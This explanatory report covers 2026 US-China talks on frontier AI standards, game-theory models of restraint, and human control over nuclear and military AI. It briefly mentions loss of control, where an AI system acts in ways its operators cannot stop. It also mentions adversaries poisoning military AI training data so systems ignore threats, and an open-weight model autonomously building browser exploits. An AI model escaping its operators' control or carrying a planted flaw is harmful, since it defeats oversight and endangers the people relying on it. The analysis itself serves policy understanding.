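# US-China talks on standards for frontier AI models, and whether they can shape global norms

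## What frontier AI standards are and how a two-country agreement could spread

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and since September 2026 the two governments have had an official forum for discussing the dangers of those models. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue, but their announcements are otherwise nearly identical (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a direct channel for AI incidents. According to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the negotiators had in mind incidents that threaten national security.

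No other country takes part in the talks, but a bank in Jakarta or a hospital in Nairobi may well use an American or Chinese model, and would be affected by what the two governments agree, or fail to agree, about how developers test such models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that a global conversation about the gravest risks needs these two countries to build the foundation for everyone else. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) writes that citizens worldwide have little room to shape decisions that affect their lives. Both could be right. It is still unclear whether an agreement between two rivals would hold, or how it would reach other countries.

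The SI Dialogue is Track 1, the diplomatic term for talks between governments. Track 2 talks are between experts without official authority, and Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, convenes some of them. Track 1.5 is a hybrid of the two. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on August 25 that brought together Chinese agencies, think tanks and American participants including the Asia Society. Experts can draft and test ideas on any of these tracks, but only Track 1 talks can commit a government.

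### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level rises as developers release more capable models. The research group Epoch AI tracks it with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

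So the definition itself is open to bargaining. A rule that covers only models at the very top of the index would apply only to American companies. The words "or near" bring in Chinese companies, but somebody has to decide how near. Lawmakers have sometimes treated the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability, as the European Union did in its AI Act of 2024. That figure is easy to know before release but only loosely tied to what a model can do. One of the ChinaFile contributors thinks American influence on the definition extends beyond legal texts, because Silicon Valley decides what "frontier" means and Chinese labs started pursuing coding ability when Anthropic singled it out.

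Dangerous abilities can spread through open-weight models and distillation. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer much of its ability cheaply. It appeals most to developers that are short of chips. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and its Chinese competitor Minimax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

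### Three kinds of standard

A standard is a written, repeatable specification for building, testing or reporting something. It may be voluntary or required by law. A norm is a looser, shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is written into law. For example, there is a norm that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but nobody has written a test of compliance with it.

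Standards for frontier models may be technical specifications, rules for a developer's process, or limits tied to a capability threshold. One existing test can illustrate all three. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 completed the attack path in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

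A written record of a test's network, token budget and number of attempts is a technical specification. Anyone who has it can rerun the test and should get a similar result. Small details matter a good deal because they can change that result. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full capabilities, and a tester who left the safeguards on would probably have reported weaker models.

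A process rule governs what the developer does. It might require a company to run the test before every release, protect the model's parameters from theft, and report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. A limit attaches a consequence to a test result. Under a hypothetical limit, a model that completes the network in more than five of ten attempts could not go on sale until a government had reviewed it. The result that triggers the consequence is called the capability threshold.

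Some of these are easier to check from outside than others. A foreign government can rerun a published test on any model it can access. It needs records, and perhaps inspectors, to learn whether a company followed a process. A limit on unreleased models is even harder to check, because the government must first know that the models exist.

### Who writes standards, and how they come to bind

National bodies write many of these standards. In the United States, the main body for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. CAISI says its remit includes developing best practices with industry. China has its Standardization Administration, and a network of research institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), deals with foreign institutes on model safety. Internationally, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and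 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. The companies also write their own standards, including thresholds that they can revise.

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but they gain force when someone with power over a market adopts them. A legislature can cite a standard in a statute. A government can refuse to buy products that fail it, as US federal agencies do with encryption products that don't meet a standard called FIPS 140. An export authority can make compliance a condition of a licence. World trade rules also encourage adoption, since governments that regulate a product are generally supposed to start from the relevant international standard if there is one.

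The two countries differ sharply in how they regulate AI. One ChinaFile contributor counts dozens of binding and nonbinding Chinese documents on generative AI, while Washington has mostly relied on existing law and voluntary measures. Another notes that pre-deployment review was voluntary, and lasted 30 days, even under the executive order that followed Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company judged too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. The same agreed text could therefore bind Chinese developers but serve only as a recommendation to American ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" if neither side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-through.

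### Why some agreements hold by themselves

Whether anyone needs to police an agreement depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Two simple games from game theory illustrate a case where policing is needed and one where it isn't. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. Most of what follows depends only on how each country ranks the outcomes, not on the exact numbers.

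In the first hypothetical case, the United States and China are choosing a common testing method. The United States prefers method A, which its own laboratories already use, and China prefers method B.

| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game, like the one in gametheory.net's entry *Battle of the Sexes*, where a couple chooses between a boxing match and the opera. It has two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice. If both use A, China's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it switched alone, so it stays with A even though it would have preferred B. The agreement therefore needs no inspector, but the two sides must first agree on a method, which is the difficult part.

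The payoffs also show the value of talks. Suppose the two sides never confer and each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the methods. The United States picks A three times in five and China picks it two times in five, so they match only 48% of the time and each gets 1.2 on average. Either would do better by accepting the other's favourite, which is worth 2 to the side that accepts it.

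The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied this reasoning to radio and telecommunications in his 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power*. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no side can do better without another doing worse, and the set of such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. Both matching cells in the table lie on this frontier. Krasner accepts that states needed institutions to reach it at all, but he argues that it has many points, and that the states' relative power better explains where on it they ended up than any shared effort to fix a market failure does.

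His cases suggest that states form an agreement when none of them can solve the problem alone. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so no state could settle the allocation of the radio spectrum by itself, and states built a common regime. In remote sensing, the observation of other countries' territory from satellites, states with satellites could go ahead without anyone's consent. States did not agree on basic principles, and no regime formed. Where regimes existed, their rules shifted as national power shifted. A testing method agreed in 2026 would presumably reflect the balance of power that year, and the weaker side would ask to reopen it after catching up.

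AI testing fits the table imperfectly. Both sides need access to a shared method, but a test loses value once developers can train their models on the questions. Singer suggests that the two governments compare how they structure "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, while withholding any specialist biological knowledge and the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. That seems workable for designing a test, but each side would have to take the other's results partly on trust.

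Now suppose that the two countries consider holding back, for instance by delaying models that cross a dangerous threshold.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). If China holds back, the United States gets 4 (its best outcome) by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 (its worst outcome) by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same holds for China. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

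Repeated interaction can sustain restraint if each country can see what the other does. Suppose each country holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one, and suppose cheating goes unnoticed for *k* periods. A country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in each of those periods, then 2 instead of 3 in every later period. Restraint is therefore worth keeping only if δ raised to the power *k* is at least one half. This means δ must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, and about 0.84 if it takes four. Slow detection requires governments to be much more patient, which is the argument for verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. The threat of later punishment loses its force if a government believes that a short burst of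 racing could decide the contest permanently.

The payoffs also reflect each government's beliefs, which can change. A government might come to fear that racing ahead alone would end in loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its operators don't intend and can't reliably stop or correct. It might then value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. If both governments did so, joint restraint would become stable, and each would need only reassurance that the other saw the danger too. Much of the disagreement about whether restraint is possible is about how highly governments value racing alone.

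### The balance of models and chips in late 2026

The United States leads China in frontier models by several months. Epoch AI, using data up to early 2026, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In May, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) and Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) both put the prospective gap at up to nine months. Parekh attributes this to Washington and the American labs acting against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, had reported a gap of around 3 percent, the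 lowest on record. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, since one measures performance and the other measures time. But each government prefers the measure that favors its own side, and they will probably disagree over method A and method B in the same way.

The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centers has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's 10% share somewhat understates what Chinese developers have been able to use,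 because it counts only chips located in China, and Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips just outside the country.

On Krasner's logic, such a lopsided balance might tempt Washington to do without an agreement, as the states with satellites did. But open weights give it a reason to want one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. An unsafe Chinese release is therefore a problem inside the United States regardless of who has more chips, and in that respect AI looks more like the radio spectrum.

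### Four routes to other countries

A common test becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, because a developer can run it once and use the result in all of them. Joint restraint, by contrast, gives countries a reason to stay out, because they can pick up the business or military advantage that the others have given up. Either kind of agreement could still spread in several ways.

The two governments could offer their text to other countries as a draft, at the United Nations or in the ISO/IEC committee. This is the most legitimate route because other states would get a say, but it is probably also the slowest. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication, and AI tests may become outdated in that time. Few models could once pass the test called The Last Ones, but by August 2026 UK AISI and CAISI were noting that this was no longer true. Brookings' *How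 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists expansion to international cooperation among the issues the dialogue has yet to address.

Standards spread faster through market access. A government with a large market admits only products that meet its standard, and foreign producers comply to keep their customers there. The European Union's privacy law spread far beyond Europe this way. If Washington and Beijing both required the same test, nearly every developer would have to pass it. But this pressure works on sellers, and most countries only buy frontier models. It would push a developer in Paris to comply but do little to help a ministry in Accra find out whether the model it has licensed is safe. It also works poorly on open-weight models, because they can be downloaded from abroad.

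Standards are more likely to reach countries that buy AI through exports and aid. A supplier of chips, cloud services or cheap models can include its own safety rules in the package, and the recipient adopts them along with the technology. China has been building the relationships for this. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month. The House committee calls the distribution of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China, though this is the judgment of a rival's legislature. The United States has more chips to offer. Exports and aid will spread a common standard only if both suppliers attach the same one; otherwise, the world could easily end up with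 two sets of rules.

Finally, companies may apply a rule everywhere, even without a treaty or foreign law, because keeping separate versions of a model costs more than complying. If a developer tests a model before releasing it in the United States, its customers in Brazil get a tested model too. This works best when there are few companies to persuade and they run the model on their own servers, where they can quickly update safeguards for all users. The American industry comes close to meeting these conditions, but the Chinese industry does not. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Many of the Chinese companies release open weights, and a user who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards. Testing such a model before release still covers users in every country,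 but controls added later reach only users who choose to install them.

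## Human control of weapons, from the 2024 Geneva talks to Shenzhen

The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI in May 2024, their first, two years before they agreed to start the present dialogue. Later that year the two presidents affirmed one sentence about nuclear weapons, which Asia Society still described in June 2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The sentence does not cover testing of frontier models, but other governments have had two years to adopt it, ignore it or vote on it, so it offers an early test of whether US-China agreements on AI influence other countries.

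### One round in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. They announced only that their officials would meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. They did not pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, although press reports beforehand had raised hopes that they would.

Those officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation had two leaders, the senior director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led China's delegation. Asia Society notes that neither government put its arms control officials in charge. Beijing chose the department that handles general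 relations with Washington, which suggests that it saw AI as one more issue in a difficult relationship.

The two governments published separate accounts afterwards. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. American officials had told reporters before the meeting that export controls were not open to negotiation, so the American delegation could not settle China's main complaint.

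Asia Society attributes the lack of a second round mainly to staffing. It argues that the channel ended when the American administration changed in January 2025 because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it, without institutions that had technical capacity and authority over frontier models. This makes some sense, since a model-testing body keeps most of its staff when a president leaves and would have had unfinished work to bring to the next meeting. The State Department's envoy post, by contrast, disappeared in the transition.

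But staffing probably explains less than Asia Society suggests. By China's account, the meeting included officials from its science, industry and internet agencies and people from the US Commerce Department, so it was not purely diplomatic. Asia Society also thinks that both governments still lacked the right institutions in June 2026, a month after they had agreed to talk again. If that gap did not prevent a restart in 2026, it is hard to see why it would have prevented a second round in 2024. The gap may better explain why the Geneva talks produced no joint project that a new administration would have had to cancel.

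The rival explanation is that export controls and mistrust ended the talks. In July 2024 China suspended separate consultations on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, which showed that it would drop a security channel over an unrelated dispute. The United States also tightened its chip export controls again on December 2, 2024, just over two weeks after Biden and Xi last met. Yet China did not suspend the AI talks in the summer of 2024, and it still anticipated a second round in its account of an August meeting between National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

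No public document settles the matter. Most likely, mistrust made it easy to postpone a second meeting until the American election, and thin staffing left few people in either government with a reason to push for one afterwards. The election may have mattered more than either. The new administration had its own view of AI and would have had to choose to continue talks that had been held only once.

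### What the Lima statement covers

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes their main statement on AI, which affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the White House, the leaders also wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no joint document, but each government included the commitment to human control, in matching terms, in its own account of the meeting. Neither announced any further work on it.

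Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of systems through which a state runs its nuclear forces. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, lists situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands among the network's functions. The Lima wording refers to a "decision", so it covers decision-making but does not address the others.

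A government could keep to the Lima statement even if software determined almost everything its president knew when making the decision. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports, with high confidence, that missiles are on their way. Another system ranks the possible responses and recommends one. The president has perhaps ten minutes to decide, no evidence except what the two systems have supplied, and an adviser who says the software performed very well in exercises. If the president approves the recommendation, a human has made the decision, as the statement requires.

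RSIS gives several reasons to take this kind of failure seriously. Developers have little real data to train such systems on, so a model that does well in simulation may struggle in operation. An adversary could poison the training data to make a system ignore particular threats, and nobody might notice until a crisis. People under pressure may also rely too much on a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's. Most of these dangers arise in early warning and targeting advice, before anyone reaches the decision that the Lima statement keeps under human control.

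The statement also has no provision for verification, so each side has to rely on the other's self-interest. Verification would be difficult to add because states keep their nuclear command systems isolated and secret. A foreign inspector who saw an officer turn a key could not rule out a software change hours later that let the system bypass the officer.

Governments keep humans in control of nuclear weapons mainly out of self-interest, because leaders have little to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said a few weeks before Lima that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which has a motive to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter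 for that purpose, though by most accounts duty officers still had to carry out the last step.

The commitment will probably hold because both countries were already doing what it says, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that they could agree on something that required them to give something up. Still, reaching it took some effort. An American official publicly asked China and Russia for such a commitment in May 2024, and China gave one six months later. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, treats the commitment as a product of the Geneva talks. If that is right, the talks were worth holding, even though they were poorly equipped and lasted only one round.

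### How other nuclear powers responded

Britain and France's commitment to human control over nuclear use is older and broader than the Lima statement, so it is not evidence that the statement influenced them. In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, they and the United States promised human "control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers early warning and advice, and "executing" covers what happens after the order. The American government had therefore already accepted a broader rule than the one it agreed with China. If the idea spread at all between 2022 and 2024, it spread from the three Western powers to China in a narrower form.

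Russia has joined neither text. Its position became clearer in the autumn of 2025, when Mexico brought a resolution on AI in nuclear command to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. In the resolution, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It also went well beyond that statement, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole and urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems would not by itself start a decision to use the weapons. It urged those states to tell others voluntarily how they were carrying out the policies.

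The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN General Assembly's official record gives the final vote on December 1, 2025 as 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor, and the two governments behind the Lima statement voted differently.

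RSIS reports that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose their arrangements.

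Some countries without nuclear weapons also had doubts about the text. In the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan says it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but wanted more detail on what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular and on how the follow-up work should proceed. Egypt also voted in favor, but regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to try to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

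A government could oppose this resolution and still honor the Lima statement, because the resolution covers whole nuclear command systems, while the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The votes are therefore not evidence that Washington or Beijing has broken its commitment, but they do suggest that neither wants to expand it. A state that asks for more recognition of AI's benefits in nuclear command presumably intends to use AI there, most likely for early warning and planning, which the Lima statement does not restrict.

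The United States hardened its position on military AI more generally in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a second resolution, which invited states to a three-day exchange of views on AI in the military domain. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favor and 5 against, with Burundi, North Korea, Israel and Russia joining the United States. China either supported the text or did not vote, since it was not among the opponents or the five states that abstained.

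Countries without nuclear weapons have been much more willing to endorse human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) carries an Associated Press report on a meeting of the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. On December 4, 2026, they called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

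According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy thinks the two countries should extend their consensus "horizontally" to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take it into the UN and other multilateral forums. He also thinks they should deepen it "vertically" with detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines that both can accept.

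In the horizontal part, adding Britain and France would achieve little because they already promise more. Russia is the important addition. Its stated objection in 2025 was to the forum and the order of discussion, which talks among the nuclear powers would address, at least on paper. The vertical part is harder but would do more for safety. For example, a red line might require a warning from sensors whose data does not pass through the AI system before anyone presents a launch option to the president. Two governments could adopt such a procedure without showing each other their software, although neither could easily confirm that the other was following it.

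### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On November 20, after returning to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. The understanding would go well beyond Lima because it would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

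It is difficult to tell how far the understanding goes, because Bessent described it in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's preferred term for AI. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

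Taken literally, a rule requiring human control of any military decision would stop a warship's missile defenses from firing automatically, which navies allow because an incoming missile can arrive before a sailor can respond. It would also be stricter than the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. A rule that covered only the launch of major operations would permit almost anything once an operation had begun, so a general could order an offensive and leave software to choose every target.

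Nobody outside the meeting can check which version the leaders had in mind. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Trump said only that the two sides agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) quotes China's account, which says that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This general principle is compatible with what Bessent said, but it does not confirm a specific rule about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

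Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but he had a reason to put it in the best light because he was presenting it as one of the trip's main achievements. Both governments published the same commitment from Lima in 2024, so the General Assembly could quote it a year later. The Shenzhen understanding, by contrast, gives other countries no text to quote, sign or improve.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. Trump and Xi met even though the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips earlier that week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Their meeting is a little more evidence that chip controls alone do not explain the silence after Geneva.

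### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Hours after Bessent's interview, diplomats in Geneva finished a week of negotiations on much the same question. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms, had spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries took a first step toward rules by accepting a text that defines such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

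The November talks ended after four in the morning on the 21st with a decision to develop rules within two years. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report, says that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the final text leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. One diplomat told AFP that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but "at least it remains a possibility".

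The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia was more obstructive than the United States in the closing days, judging by Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) and by AFP, which says that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) holds both countries responsible for the lack of a treaty mandate. The convention works by consensus, so a determined minority has far more power there than in the General Assembly, where a very large majority favors action, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

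AFP does not list China among the opponents. China has said since 2018 that it favors a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the convention, it called weapons unacceptable only if, among other things, they operate without human intervention throughout and cannot be stopped once started. A weapon with a working off switch would not meet that definition. When Beijing speaks of keeping AI under human control, it may therefore mean something much weaker than a person approving each attack.

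There is no documented link between Shenzhen and Geneva, despite the timing. The Reuters report in AsiaOne does not mention the UN talks, and the AFP report in Geo News does not mention Trump and Xi. American conduct also counts against a connection. If the US administration had wanted to turn the Shenzhen understanding into a world rule, it could have offered it that same week in Geneva, where 128 governments were already looking for wording. Instead, it argued for a slower, nonbinding process. This may reflect its dislike of UN regulation, which it had made plain in 2025, more than any reluctance about human control. The experts who will draft the rules have two years, and the United States or China could still propose the Shenzhen language to them, but the two countries would first have to agree on what that language was.

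## The official dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. As far as is publicly known, the two governments have published matching text about AI only once, in three sentences in September. Everything else comes from one side's announcements or from officials' remarks, such as Bessent's claim about military AI.

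### From Beijing to New York

When Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, the two sides described their AI agreement differently. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but did not specify its scope. Bessent spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols" and ranked them with trade and investment as the trip's three most important achievements. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors (which include criminals and terrorist groups).

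A protocol of that kind would demand much more than a dialogue. It would probably demand more of China than of the United States, because it would have to cover open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda, a "race to the top" on safety in which the two sides would "check brakes before setting off". That sounds more like a discussion of how developers in both countries make their models safe.

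Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. On July 21, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that they would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, on dates not yet set. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected the US to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened at the summit.

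The officials met in New York on September 20, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit, for economic and trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI in its headline but discusses it only in the last sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the two teams discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

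Trade negotiators have run these talks, unlike those in 2024. One clear advantage is that Bessent and He have to keep meeting about tariffs, so AI can stay on the agenda even when nobody in either capital is pushing for a separate meeting on it. But the AI talks would be at risk if the trade consultations broke down, and evaluating models is not part of either man's job. CAISI, which does evaluate them, belongs to the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury. Technical staff may well have attended the New York talks, but the published accounts don't name any. Asia Society's complaint that the 2024 talks lacked institutions with technical capacity may therefore apply to these as well.

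### The September texts

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25 and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *White House: Leaders of China and US Agree to Say "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but could cooperate more, and that they should keep the technology under human control. Trump reportedly replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. This is weak evidence of what Trump thinks, because Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives no source for his reply, which reads more like a Chinese official summary than like Trump.

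The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit came out late on Friday, September 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed a few hours later, on Saturday. Its passage on AI is the same as the one in the State Council's announcement. Each government published its own list of results, and the presidents did not sign a joint document. The two governments' passages on AI compare as follows.

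| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the dialogue** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
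| **Incident channel** | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| **Word for the technology** | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The two sides evidently negotiated most of this wording together. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the New York meeting, or the presidents' conversation, as the first. The American text says "by" November and the Chinese text says "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. Sputnik's Chinese report renders the American phrase as "before November".

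The omissions from the texts are more important than what they include. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the dialogue as regular, but the governments promised only one further exchange and did not say how often they would meet after that. They also did not name anyone to lead the dialogue, say which models it would cover, or define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Since the stated purpose is to exchange views, a government could fully comply with the agreement by attending and listening, without changing anything it does.

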